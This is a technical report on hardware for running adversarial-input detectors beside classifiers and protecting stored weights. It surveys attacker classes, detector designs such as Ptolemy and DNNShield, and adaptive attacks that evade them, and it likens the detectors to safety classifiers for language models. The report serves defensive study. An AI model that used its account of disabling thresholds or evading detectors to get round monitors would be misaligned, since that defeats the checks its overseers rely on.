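# Secure hardware for running adversarial-input detectors and storing model weights

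## The classifier, its detector and the hardware they run on

Secure hardware for machine learning means the chips, memories and cryptographic keys that keep a trained model secret, unaltered and available while it runs. Some systems run a classifier, which makes the system's decisions, alongside a detector, which judges whether someone has altered an input to cause a wrong decision. Both models are long lists of numbers stored in memory, which a chip uses in its calculations for every input. An attacker who can rewrite those numbers, or the short program that uses them, can change the decisions without altering the input.

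A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. A camera system might sort a picture into "pedestrian", "cyclist" or "empty road". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers. Each layer computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is the layer's input, W is a weight matrix (a table of numbers set by training), b is a short list of offsets, and f is a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A last layer that turns 64 numbers into ten class scores has a 10 × 64 matrix, or 640 weights, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplying a weight by an input and adding the product to a running sum. An accelerator is a chip, or a block within one, with many multiply-accumulate units, which are circuits built for this step.

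An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on ResNet-110, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The classifier was right on 92.49% of the unaltered test pictures. The researchers then applied projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly uses the weights to work out which small change to each pixel most increases the classifier's error, and makes that change. Accuracy fell to 0%, although no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

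A detector is a second model, or a simpler test, that judges whether an input is adversarial. Yun and colleagues built one that checks whether the values inside the classifier's layers are consistent with one another. It scores each input, and the system rejects any input whose score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold that rejects about 5% of clean pictures, the classifier and detector together handled 99.27% of the PGD pictures correctly, counting a rejection as correct. Against three other standard attacks, the figure was between 88.86% and 96.14%. The detector somewhat reduced performance on clean pictures, of which 88.70% were accepted and classified correctly. The safety classifiers that screen a language model's prompts and replies play the same role as this detector.

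### From sensor to decision

Suppose the classifier and detector process images from a camera. The sensor writes pixels into memory, and a program crops and scales them to the size the classifier needs. The accelerator fetches the first layer's weights, does the multiplications and stores the intermediate values, then repeats this for each layer until the last one produces ten class scores. The detector runs the intermediate values through small networks of its own, reruns the classifier on lightly transformed copies of the image, and produces two partial scores. It converts both to a common scale using stored tables of scores from clean images, then adds their squares. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the program raises a signal that blocks the classifier's answer, and the system responds as its designers chose, for example by asking a person or stopping the vehicle.

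To set the threshold, Yun and colleagues score n honest inputs, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false-alarm rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. For 5,000 pictures and α = 5%, k is 4,751, so the threshold is the 4,751st lowest score. On another 5,000 honest pictures, the detector raised 279 false alarms, or 5.58%. The rule holds only while new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. A new camera or a change in preprocessing requires a new threshold, so somebody must have a legitimate way to overwrite it.

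For the block to work, the weights of both models must be intact, and so must the detector's tables of honest scores, the threshold, the program that prepares the input and orders the steps, and the signal at the end. If the weights are one-byte integers, the chip also needs the scale factors that turn them back into real values. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026), a study of hardware defences for language-model accelerators, lists this quantization data among the things to protect, along with the weights and the low-level control code.

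The weights take up millions of bytes, while the threshold needs perhaps four and the blocking signal can be one bit. In *Ptolemy* (2020), a research design that adds adversarial-input detection to an accelerator, the longest detection program has about 30 instructions and takes up less than 100 bytes. A small controller makes the final decision between adversarial and benign. Changing that controller's output would disable the detector as completely as losing all its weights.

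### Chips and memories

Systems like this run on several kinds of chip, and many products combine them. A CPU, the general-purpose processor of a computer, runs any program but has relatively few arithmetic units. A microcontroller combines a modest CPU with memory and sensor connections on one inexpensive chip, for use inside other devices. A GPU, which began as a graphics processor, has thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. An FPGA has circuits that its owner sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file called the bitstream. An ASIC has circuits fixed at manufacture for one purpose; many accelerators are ASICs. The choice of chip affects security as well as speed, because an attacker might replace an FPGA's bitstream, and an ASIC's designer has to trust the factory that makes it.

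Memory matters more here than the type of processor. On-chip memory (SRAM) is on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. It is fast but takes up a lot of area, so chips have little of it. External memory, usually DRAM, is outside the processor die and holds far more. Both lose their contents without power, though DRAM does so slowly enough to matter for security. Non-volatile memory, such as flash, keeps its contents, so it holds the model while the device is off.

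Current products give a sense of scale. At the small end, STMicroelectronics' *STM32N6 series* consists of microcontrollers, some with a neural accelerator. The BirdNET Team, which makes software that recognises birds by their calls, documents a working STM32N6 device. AMD's *Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2 Product Selection Guide* (2025) covers chips that combine CPUs, FPGA circuits and arithmetic blocks. StorageReview describes another AMD chip of that family with DRAM inside its package, and NVIDIA publishes figures for its Vera Rubin server platform.

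| Memory | Capacity in current products | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | 4.2 MB (STMicroelectronics); 7.5 to 45 MB in the arithmetic blocks (AMD) | An attacker has to open the chip, disturb it, or measure its power use and radiation |
| DRAM in the processor's package | 32 GB (StorageReview); 288 GB per Rubin GPU (NVIDIA) | No wires on the circuit board to probe; software attacks remain possible |
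| DRAM outside the package | Up to 1.5 TB per Vera CPU (NVIDIA) | Probes on the wires, removal of the memory, bit flips that software causes |
| Flash outside the package | 128 MB (BirdNET Team) | Anyone with the board can try to read or rewrite it, even with the power off |

This report uses the classifier and detector from *A Few Large Shifts* as a running example. The classifier, ResNet-110, has 1,730,714 weights, and the detector has 2.59 million, about 1.5 times as many. Together they need about 4.3 MB at one byte per weight, a common format for deployed models, or about 17 MB at four bytes, the usual format in training.

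The accelerator in *Ptolemy* has 1.5 MB of on-chip memory, so the classifier alone does not fit. Yun and colleagues tried much smaller detectors. The smallest, with 73,588 weights, scored 99.63 on a PGD test, against 99.84 for the full-size version, where 100 means perfect separation of honest and adversarial inputs. The classifier and that detector together would still take up 1.8 MB. On the STM32N6, the 4.3 MB slightly exceed the on-chip memory, which must also hold the layers' intermediate values.

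Larger chips could hold both the classifier and its detector. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) simulates one accelerator with the dimensions of a phone chip and another with those of Google's first TPU, a data-centre ASIC. The phone version has 480 KB of on-chip memory, about a ninth of what the example needs, while the server version has 24 MB, which is more than enough. Speed alone gives designers little reason to add memory to small chips. In the simulations of small accelerators in *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (Xuan, Fu and colleagues, 2026), doubling the on-chip buffer from 64 to 128 KB cut running time by less than 0.8%, because the chip can fetch weights piece by piece as it needs them.

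On a small device, the weights are loaded from outside the chip during every inference. The BirdNET Team's device stores its weights in external flash, and the accelerator streams them in as it runs. The STM32N6 has no flash of its own, according to *STMicroelectronics' STM32N6 Brings Its In-House Neural-ART NPU to Bear on TinyML*, so even a model small enough for its RAM has to be loaded from outside each time the device starts. A bigger chip needs fewer transfers, but it still has to load the weights at least once after each start if its SRAM loses its contents at power-off and the permanent copy is stored off the chip.

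### What an attacker gains from the weights

Security engineers commonly divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2024), a survey led from MIT, applies this division to neural-network accelerators. For weights, confidentiality means that outsiders cannot read them. Integrity means that the chip computes with exactly the weights the developer installed. Availability means that the chip can fetch the weights and return a result in time.

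Hardware affects the detector most directly by protecting its integrity. An attacker who can only send inputs has to find one that fools the classifier and the detector at once. Researchers call this an adaptive attack because it uses knowledge of the defence. Yun and colleagues ran such attacks on their own system, with full access to both models and a search that rewarded a wrong class and penalised a high detector score. At the 5% false-alarm setting, the pair withstood only 20.7% to 23.4% of the attacks, depending on how the search balanced its two goals. Even so, the attacker had to compute a separate alteration for every picture.

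An attacker who can tamper with the stored numbers does not need such a search. If the detector's threshold is set higher than any score it can produce, it never blocks an input, and plain PGD, which the classifier and detector together had stopped 99.27% of the time, would again succeed every time. Damage to the classifier's weights can also make it misclassify ordinary inputs. Lee and colleagues point out that inference accelerators do not normally update their weights, so a corrupted bit can affect all later requests unless something detects it, whereas a model still in training can often recover.

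A breach of confidentiality does harm less directly, by making adversarial examples easier to find. Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues (2019), in *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks*, list this as a reason to steal a model, along with selling it and learning about its training data. In the running example, an attacker who had the classifier's weights, which PGD requires, but ignored the detector failed 99.27% of the time. With the detector's weights and design as well, and the same limit on pixel changes, the attacker succeeded more than three times out of four. (The second test counted only pictures that the classifier had got right beforehand, but this difference is far too small to explain the gap.) Based on these numbers, the detector's weights should be kept at least as secret as the classifier's, although the classifier is usually what a company thinks of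 as its property.

Keeping the weights secret does not stop every attack. Yun and colleagues also tried an attack that needs no weights and instead uses the classifier's answers to 1,000 queries. It reduced the accuracy of the classifier alone to 5.54%. With the detector added, accuracy was 97.62%, but the attack did not try to evade the detector, so this result is weak evidence of how the pair would perform against an attacker who can query both models and does try to evade it.

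A wrong value for the detector's stored threshold can compromise availability as well as integrity. If the threshold is too low, the detector rejects too many honest inputs. At a setting that rejects half of them, only 48.70% of clean pictures were classified correctly without raising an alarm. An attacker can also try to stop the hardware from responding, and in a car that must brake, even a late answer may be as bad as a wrong one. Isakov and colleagues note that encrypting a device's memory still leaves it open to denial of service by someone who inserts fake accesses on its bus.

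### Attackers by reach

How much of this an attacker can do depends on what they can access. Lee and colleagues distinguish attacks on components outside the chip, attacks on the chip itself, and malicious circuits added before the chip ships. They treat a compromised host computer as a further layer. Adding attackers who only send inputs makes five classes.

An attacker who can only send inputs uses the system as any customer would, by showing a picture to the camera or sending a request over a network. The classifier's answers can be enough to train an imitation of it and search for adversarial examples on the copy. Secure memory does not stop this attacker if the detector is intact but weak, because the authentic weights themselves produce the wrong answer. Xuan and colleagues, for example, put adversarial inputs outside the scope of both their 2026 secure accelerator designs. The defence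 has to come from making the models more robust. When Yun and colleagues replaced their classifier with one whose training included adversarial examples, the classifier and detector together withstood more than 93% of the adaptive attacks that had beaten the original pair most of the time.

The next attacker runs software on the same machine, for example as another customer of a shared server or through malware. An attacker who controls the operating system may be able to read or change the model before it reaches the accelerator, without needing a sophisticated attack on the accelerator itself. Trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that the operating system cannot read or alter, are designed to prevent this. An attacker without such control may still learn a network's architecture from its use of shared caches, or flip bits in DRAM by accessing neighbouring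 rows very frequently (Rowhammer).

An attacker with physical access to the device can reach its external memory and the buses, the wires that connect that memory to the processor. Isakov and colleagues describe the simplest theft, in which a probe on the memory bus records the model as it loads for a single inference. Encryption prevents the probe from capturing usable weights, but the order and timing of memory accesses can still show where one layer ends and the next begins. An attacker can also exploit how slowly DRAM loses its contents. Lee and colleagues cite a demonstration on a commercial edge accelerator in which researchers cooled the host's memory so that it kept its contents longer, restarted the machine abnormally and recovered a working model. Memory inside the processor's package has no exposed bus, so some designers of secure GPUs trust it as they trust the chip. Attackers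 with physical access are the main worry for a roadside camera or a drone, but much less of a worry for a server in a guarded building.

Attacking the chip itself takes more effort. An attacker can measure its power use or radiation, disturb its clock or supply voltage to cause errors, or open the package and probe the circuits. Isakov and colleagues note that opening chips typically requires a specialised laboratory and often destroys the device, so an attacker may need several copies. Neural networks are also hard to measure because many multiply-accumulate units run at once and blur each other's signals, and because the weights take up millions of bytes, whereas an encryption key takes up 16 or 32. Many of the attacks that Lee and colleagues survey therefore target the network's architecture instead of its weights. Physical distance doesn't always protect the chip, because researchers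 have carried out some of these attacks remotely, through a processor's own power-monitoring interface or from a circuit on the same shared FPGA as the victim.

The last class acts before the owner receives the chip. Chip designers buy circuit blocks from other companies and send their layouts to outside factories. At either stage, someone can add a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit that ordinary factory tests can miss because it may stay dormant until a rare input or signal triggers it. Both designs by Xuan and colleagues assume that everything on the accelerator chip is trustworthy and everything outside it is hostile, so they exclude such trojans. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* treats the ASIC as possibly compromised and instead trusts a small block of FPGA circuits on the same chip, which the owner configures after manufacture and uses to monitor the rest of the chip.

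## Running a classifier and a detector on one chip

A detector has to check every input before the system acts on the classifier's answer, so the two models compete for arithmetic units, memory and time. *GERALT* (Chen and Ray, 2023) estimates that adding a detection network in the obvious way takes about twice the computation of ordinary inference. For pictures only 32 pixels square, Yun and colleagues count 0.491 billion arithmetic operations per picture for their own detector and 5.25 billion for one from 2021.

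The simplest way to run both models is to add a second accelerator, but it takes extra silicon and power, and it sits idle whenever the detector has to wait for the classifier. Running the models in turn on one accelerator avoids this overhead but adds the detector's time to every decision. If the on-chip memory cannot hold both sets of weights, the chip also has to reload them for each image. Many detectors also need the classifier's intermediate values. If the detector runs on another chip, those values cross the circuit board, where someone with a probe can read or change them unless the designer encrypts and authenticates the traffic.

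How much the classifier and detector can run in parallel depends on what data the detector uses. A detector that uses only the image can start with the classifier. One that uses the values inside the classifier's layers can run one layer behind. One that compares the image with what is typical of the predicted class has to wait for the prediction.

*DNNGuard* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes a chip designed around this scheduling problem. The chip combines a CPU core that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, with an accelerator based on NVDLA, an open design from NVIDIA. The accelerator runs the classifier and a detection network at the same time, and a scheduler shifts resources between them as their workloads change. Extra instructions synchronize the two networks and pass data between them. The CPU core handles calculations that the accelerator cannot do. Because both networks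 run on one chip, less data travels to external memory, which saves time and leaves less for a probe to capture.

With six classifiers and three detection networks, DNNGuard was on average 1.42 times as fast as the best existing accelerators. Both sides of that comparison ran a classifier with a detector, so the figure does not measure how much slower this is than running the classifier alone. *A Hybrid Sparse-dense Defensive DNN Accelerator Architecture against Adversarial Example Attacks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) extended the design to sparse networks, in which many weights are zero and the chip can skip multiplying by them. One model can be sparse and the other dense, and the CPU core converts between the storage formats. The average speed-up was again 1.42 times.

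### Sorting, trees and density estimates

Besides matrix arithmetic, a detector may need operations that an array of multiply-accumulate units handles poorly. Ptolemy sorts long lists of numbers and finishes with a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many small decision trees. DeepFense estimates how common an input's internal values are among benign inputs.

A CPU can do the sorting and run the decision trees, because both consist of comparisons and branches. A slow CPU is enough for the forest. The forest in *Ptolemy* has 100 trees with an average depth of 12 and needs about 2,000 operations per picture, which a microcontroller completes in microseconds. Sorting takes much more work, since a single list can contain tens of thousands of values and the detector has many lists to sort.

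An FPGA lets the designer build a sorter or a density estimator as a circuit and run many copies in parallel. If attackers find a way around the detector, the owner can load a new bitstream that implements a different detector. An ASIC can do the same work faster and with less energy, but its maker has to choose the circuits before manufacture, and a detection rule may fail long before the chip wears out. A common compromise, used in Ptolemy, is to run the computationally heavy steps in fixed circuits and use a small program to set their order and make the final decision.

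### How Ptolemy detects an altered input

Pictures that a classifier correctly assigns to the same class tend to depend on the same small part of the network, while an adversarial example assigned to that class depends on a different part. Ptolemy records which part of the network an input depends on and compares it with the usual part for that class.

The detector starts from the score of the predicted class and works backwards. That score is a sum of products, each of which is the value of a neuron in the previous layer multiplied by a weight. The detector sorts the products by size and keeps the smallest set that adds up to at least a fraction θ of the score. In an example from *Ptolemy*, the score is 0.46 and θ is 0.6, so the products must reach 0.276. The two largest add up to 0.3, so the neurons in those products count as important. One has the value 1.0 and the other only 0.1, so a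 neuron with a small value can still matter if its weight is large.

The detector then repeats this step with each important neuron in place of the class score, finding the important neurons one layer further back until it reaches the first layer. The important neurons form the picture's activation path, which the chip stores as a bitmask with one bit per neuron, 1 for important and 0 for the rest. Even with θ at 0.9, generally fewer than 5% of the neurons are important.

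Before deployment, the developer computes the paths of training pictures that the classifier classifies correctly. For each class, the developer merges these paths with a bitwise OR into a class path, in which a bit is 1 if the neuron was important for at least one picture. The class path hardly grows after about 100 pictures. The designers tested whether class paths differ enough to be useful. On AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, the paths of ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were on average 36.2% similar. On the deeper ResNet-18, the paths of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were 61.2% similar, perhaps because classes such as cats and dogs have more in common.

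When a new picture x arrives and the classifier predicts class c, the detector computes a similarity score:

S = (number of 1s in P(x) AND P_c) ÷ (number of 1s in P(x))

Here P(x) is the picture's path, P_c is the class path, and AND keeps a 1 only where both have one. Suppose a network has ten neurons and the class path for "pedestrian" is 1101101001. An unaltered picture of a pedestrian has the path 1001101000. All four of its 1s appear in the class path, so S = 4/4 = 1. An altered picture of an empty road, which the classifier also labels "pedestrian", has the path 0011010101. Only two of its five 1s appear in the class path, so S = 2/5 = 0.4. The random forest takes S as its input and classifies the picture as adversarial or benign.

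The formula divides by the number of 1s in the picture's path because the class path, merged from many pictures, is always larger. But the more 1s a class path contains, the more easily any picture scores well. In the designers' tests, raising θ from 0.5 to 0.9 made the class paths overlap more and reduced detection accuracy from 0.94 to 0.91. An attacker who could set every bit of a stored class path to 1 would give every picture in that class a perfect score. The class paths therefore need the same protection against tampering as the weights, and Ptolemy stores its class paths in external memory with everything else it stores.

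### What Ptolemy costs

In software, the method is far too slow for a camera. The designers measured an overhead of 15.4 times the classifier's running time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet-50, a larger network. This is partly because the detector needs the separate products that an accelerator normally adds to a running sum and discards, and keeping them all takes 9 to 420 times as much memory. The sorting also can't start until the prediction is finished, and it is harder to divide among thousands of arithmetic units than matrix arithmetic is.

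To save memory, the accelerator recomputes the few products that the detector needs. The designers also simplified the detector in two ways. One change replaces sorting with a fixed threshold. The chip compares each product with the threshold as soon as it is computed, and stores a single bit. The other change makes the detector work from the first layer to the last, instead of from last to first, so that it picks out each finished layer's largest outputs while the accelerator works on the next layer. The table gives the running time of the classifier and detector together as a multiple of the classifier's time alone.

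| Version of Ptolemy | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backwards, with sorting | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Backwards, sorting only in the later half of the network | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backwards, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forwards, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The added circuits increase the accelerator's area by 5.2%, or 0.08 square millimetres. An extra 96 KB of on-chip memory accounts for 3.9 percentage points of this. The rest is two sorting units, a circuit that merges sorted lists, and small additions to the multiply-accumulate units. These numbers come from a detailed circuit design and a simulator, not from a manufactured chip.

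Ptolemy's headline figure of 2% more running time is for its fastest version on AlexNet. The same version doubles the running time on ResNet-18. Energy use rises more than running time, because running the detector alongside the classifier saves time but doesn't reduce the total computation. On AlexNet, energy use rises by 16% with 16-bit numbers and by 33% with the 8-bit numbers that many deployed models use.

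The table also suggests that most of the saving comes from simplifying the detector. Even with dedicated sorting circuits, the full method takes 12.3 times as long as the classifier alone on AlexNet, which is not much better than software. Limiting the full method to AlexNet's last three layers works nearly as well as the fixed threshold, taking 1.1 times as long as the classifier alone with almost no loss of accuracy.

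*Ptolemy* measures accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating normal inputs from adversarial ones. Against five standard attacks on AlexNet, the full method averaged 0.94. The slower versions beat an earlier path-based detector by up to 0.02, but the fastest version scored 0.03 below it.

None of those five attacks took account of the detector, so the designers also built an adaptive attack. It picks an unaltered picture from another class and alters the input to bring the values in AlexNet's layers as close as possible to those the picture produces. The attack had no limit on the size of its alterations, but they turned out small, and all the altered pictures fooled the classifier. Detection became less accurate as the attack matched more layers, but the designers still concluded that Ptolemy withstands adaptive attacks.

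That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. To evade Ptolemy, a picture only needs important neurons that fall mostly within the class path, which combines the paths of many pictures. The attack instead tried to reproduce all the values of one particular picture, which is much harder. The designers chose this goal because sorting and thresholds have no usable gradient, which attacks such as PGD follow to find a better alteration. Yun and colleagues faced a similar obstacle in their own detector, so they replaced the steps that block the gradient with smooth approximations and attacked the detector's score directly. This adaptive attack beat the detector most of the time.

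### Extra networks and repeated passes

*Ptolemy* reads the classifier's internal values. Other designs run additional networks or run the classifier more than once, and use special hardware to make that practical.

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) places several "defenders" beside the classifier on an FPGA. Most are copies of the classifier, trained further so that their internal values for each class form a tight cluster. These defenders measure how far a new image's values lie from the centre of the predicted class's cluster, and raise an alarm if the distance is greater than for nearly all non-adversarial images. Another type of defender holds a dictionary of small pixel patterns for each class, tries to rebuild the image from them, and raises an alarm if the result is poor. A final step combines the alarms into one probability that the input is adversarial.

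Standard accelerators have no circuits for the distance and dictionary steps, so Rouhani and colleagues chose an FPGA. Their software measures how much of the chip each defender would occupy, then chooses how many defenders to use and where to place them within the customer's limits on time and energy.

They tested DeepFense against an attacker who knew everything about the system, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is easy to classify by current standards. One defender stopped 46% of the attacks and rejected 6.9% of legitimate digits, while sixteen stopped 84% and rejected 27.6%. With a more lenient setting, sixteen defenders rejected only 8.4% of legitimate digits but stopped only 66% of the attacks. This was progress in 2017, since three earlier defences had stopped at most 1%. Still, a system that rejects more than a quarter of legitimate inputs is hard to use, and each extra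 defender of the main type adds another network the size of the classifier. When Ptolemy's designers rebuilt DeepFense on their own hardware, the fastest version of Ptolemy had 89% less time overhead than DeepFense with a single defender.

*DNNShield* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the classifier itself as the detector. The chip runs the classifier once normally, then again without some of its smaller weights, choosing at random how many to drop from each part of the network. An unaltered image usually gets similar class scores both times, whereas an adversarial example's scores change more. The chip drops more weights when the first answer is more confident, because some attacks produce wrong answers with very high confidence, and dropping only a few weights does not disturb those answers.

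The detector adds up the differences between the two sets of class scores. If the total is clearly low or clearly high, it decides at once, which happens for more than 80% of inputs. Otherwise it repeats the noisy run and averages the results, up to four or eight runs. If the result is still unclear, the detector treats the input as benign. This reduces false alarms but makes attacks easier, because an attacker only needs to keep the total in the uncertain range.

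On an FPGA, the classifier and detector together took 1.53 times as long as the unprotected classifier for ResNet-50 and 2 times as long for VGG16, another image classifier. On a GPU, the software version took 15 to 25 times as long, partly because it spent most of the extra time generating random numbers with a function that Samavatian and colleagues describe as apparently unoptimised. On a CPU, it took only 2.43 to 4.47 times as long, although the CPU was far slower overall. The protection required about 1% more of the FPGA's logic and 4.5% more dynamic power. *HASI* (Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the design that took a similar 1.58 to 2 times as long as the unprotected classifier.

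DNNShield detected 86% of adversarial examples on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet-50, with false alarms on 6% of unaltered pictures. Its designers also built an adaptive attack that makes the class scores of an altered picture resemble those of an unaltered one. Against the strongest form of this attack, DNNShield caught only 39% of the adversarial examples on ResNet-50. That form fooled the unprotected classifier in only 31% of attempts, so about 19% of attempts got past both the classifier and the detector, and the alterations were plainly visible. A milder form got through 16% of the time with less than a fifth of the distortion.

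Chen and Ray, by contrast, designed GERALT to avoid repeating computation. It builds on feature squeezing, a detection method that simplifies the picture in several ways and checks whether the classifier's output changes. This normally requires running the whole classifier several times. GERALT instead runs three small detection networks and passes their intermediate values to the last layers of the classifier, so the classifier skips its own early layers. A buffer on the FPGA holds these values, so they never have to leave the chip.

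When Chen and Ray combined the two networks by simply resizing the values to suit AlexNet, its accuracy on traffic signs fell from 93.63% to at most 76.57%. After they changed the structure of the detection network, the combined system reached 94.70% accuracy, detected 94.8% of adversarial examples, and ran about three times as fast as the same task on standard accelerator designs. However, they tested it with only one attack, DeepFool, which is not designed to evade detectors. The shared layers also create a risk, because damage to the weights of the small networks would affect both the classification and the check on it.

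Detection can save energy. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) attaches a small two-layer detector to a single layer of the classifier, chosen because adversarial alterations change its values strongly. If the detector flags the picture, the chip skips the remaining layers. The saving depends on the share of inputs that are adversarial, which is presumably close to zero for most cameras.

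### Hiding the detector

In all these designs, an attacker benefits from knowing how the detector works, and two patent applications describe ways to hide this. *Defending Machine Learning Systems from Adversarial Attacks* (Kruthiveti Subrahmanyeswara Sai, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), filed in 2019 by the car electronics maker Harman International, describes a detection module with no direct external interface. The module receives the classifier's input and output inside the system and computes a score. To do this it can, for instance, run a simpler substitute network and compare that network's internal values with those that are usual for the predicted class. If the score passes a threshold, the system notifies the user or consults another source. Because no outside program can call the module, an attacker cannot feed it test inputs and read its scores.

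IBM's patent application *Adversarial Input Identification Using Reduced Precision Deep Neural Networks* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes running the same input through two networks with the same structure but different numerical precision, such as 32-bit and 8-bit numbers. Non-adversarial inputs should produce similar results in both, so the system discards an input if the difference exceeds a threshold. The second network can be encrypted to hide the precision of its layers from the attacker. The method suits accelerators that already support several number formats, and it needs no sorting or trees.

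Samavatian and colleagues ran a similar test while developing DNNShield. They compared the classifier's answer with that of a less precise version and treated any disagreement as a sign of attack. This caught many ordinary adversarial examples, but fewer than half of those built to produce very confident wrong answers. IBM's design might do better because it compares lists of internal values, which carry more information than the final class, but a patent application is not evidence that it does.

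Hiding the detector is useful. Yun and colleagues' system withstood 97.62% of the attacks that only queried the classifier and ignored the detector, but fewer than a quarter of the strongest adaptive attacks. The adaptive attacks also used the weights of both models, so hiding the detector probably explains only part of the difference, and it helps only while the detector stays secret. Withholding the score also removes the easiest way for an attacker who cannot see the weights to tell whether each small change to the input helps.

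Yet the system's behaviour reveals the verdict. If a vehicle stops or a gate calls a guard, an observer learns that the detector raised an alarm. DNNShield makes extra passes for doubtful inputs, and Sterneck and colleagues' detector stops the calculation early for flagged ones, so someone who can time either system's response may also learn roughly what the score was.

Attackers can also practise on a different detector from the one they want to evade. *SpaNN* (2025) presents a detector for adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene to mislead a camera. Its developers built patches to evade SpaNN and tried them on other detectors. The patches evaded those too, and reduced the detection rates of two of them far below the rates reported by those detectors' developers for adaptive attacks. SpaNN resisted the patches better than the other detectors did. So keeping a detector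 secret offers limited protection if it resembles published ones.

### Detection rates under adaptive attack

The detection rates from before 2025 are mainly of historical interest, because most were measured against attackers who did not try to evade the detector, and such results have repeatedly failed to hold up. Sterneck and colleagues point out that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner evaded a series of early detectors with attacks designed for each one. *GraphRectify* (2026), which studies how to transfer a detector from one classifier to another, notes that detectors that seem reliable against ordinary attacks can often be bypassed, so its final evaluation uses attacks that target the classifier and detector together.

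Yun and colleagues compared their own detector with five older ones under Orthogonal-PGD, an attack that uses knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and set the detectors to reject 5% of unaltered pictures. Four of the older detectors, published between 2019 and 2021, stopped none of the attacks. The fifth, BEYOND, stopped 13.8%, although it had earlier achieved an AUC above 0.99 against PGD. Yun and colleagues' detector stopped 33.7%. When the limit was lowered to about 2.6, BEYOND stopped 88.38% and their own detector stopped 75.40%, so a detector can still be useful if something else keeps the alterations very small.

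*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks could substantially bypass existing patch defences, but that some defences held up relatively well. These relied on large, complex models, on randomness, or on properties that all effective patches share. The paper's explanation is that complexity and randomness make it hard to compute a useful gradient. This protects a system only until someone finds a better way to search for attacks. The same limit applies to DNNShield, whose designers found that an attack that accounted for the random noise never converged. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) warn that a defence can look robust merely because the attack cannot optimise through it.

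Their own detector, from November 2026, is among the newest, and they trained it on adaptive attacks from the start. It begins as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the true class of adversarial pictures. In use, each model processes the picture once. The detector checks the probability its own network gives to the classifier's answer, and rejects the picture if that probability is too low for that class. The hardware needs only matrix arithmetic, a subtraction and one stored threshold per class, with no sorting, trees or density estimates.

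Between 51% and 58% of the adversarial examples from the adaptive attacks that fooled the classifier still evaded the detector when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8. The rate depended on the set of pictures and the attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far then limited the total change to the picture instead of the change to each pixel. The detector had not been trained on attacks of this kind. About 95% of the adversarial examples evaded it on CIFAR-10 and on a set of photographed house numbers, compared with 37.6% on STL-10. The false-alarm rate was a little over 5% on all three sets.

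Hardware can't improve these numbers, because an accelerator only computes the same verdict sooner. Greater speed can even make a weak detector raise false alarms more often. A vehicle camera that checks 30 pictures a second and wrongly rejects 5% of them raises about 90 false alarms a minute, and the designer has to decide how the vehicle should respond to each one.

Fast detection hardware is still useful when the detection rule is weak. It makes it practical to stop attackers who use standard tools and don't know about the detector, and it forces the rest to do more work or accept more visible alterations, as the tests of DNNShield show. How useful the hardware remains after a rule fails depends on how specialised the chip is. Ptolemy's sorting units are of little use to a detector like Vashagh and Razavi-Far's. DNNGuard's accelerator could run that detector and most other detection networks,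 and an FPGA could run almost any new design that fits on it. Samavatian and colleagues criticise DNNGuard because its designers did not evaluate how well a particular detector recognises attacks. This is a serious gap for the security of the system, but a chip that has to outlast several detectors benefits from not depending on any one of them.

A designer would do well to retrain the classifier on adversarial examples before adopting a faster detector. Retraining greatly helped Yun and colleagues' own detector, and it also helped BEYOND. With a threshold that rejects 25% of clean images, BEYOND withstood 19.45% of adaptive attacks alongside the ordinary classifier and 93.20% alongside the retrained one. Retraining takes a lot of computation and can make the classifier less accurate on clean images, but it adds no weights or circuits.

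## Detecting adversarial inputs from power, currents and event counters

Most of the detectors described so far use the classifier's weights or internal values, which many device owners do not have. For example, a camera maker may license a classifier as a sealed program that takes a picture and returns a class. The maker can still measure how much power the chip draws while the program runs.

A digital circuit draws extra current when its bits switch between 0 and 1, and which bits switch depends on the data it processes. An adversarial picture that the classifier labels "dog" tends to produce different values inside the network than a real photograph of a dog does, so its power use should differ a little too. A monitor can learn the normal power signal for each class and raise an alarm when a picture's signal does not fit the class the classifier reports. It can also use radiation from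 the chip or counts of events inside an accelerator, such as how many of a layer's outputs are zero.

### Power traces from a microcontroller

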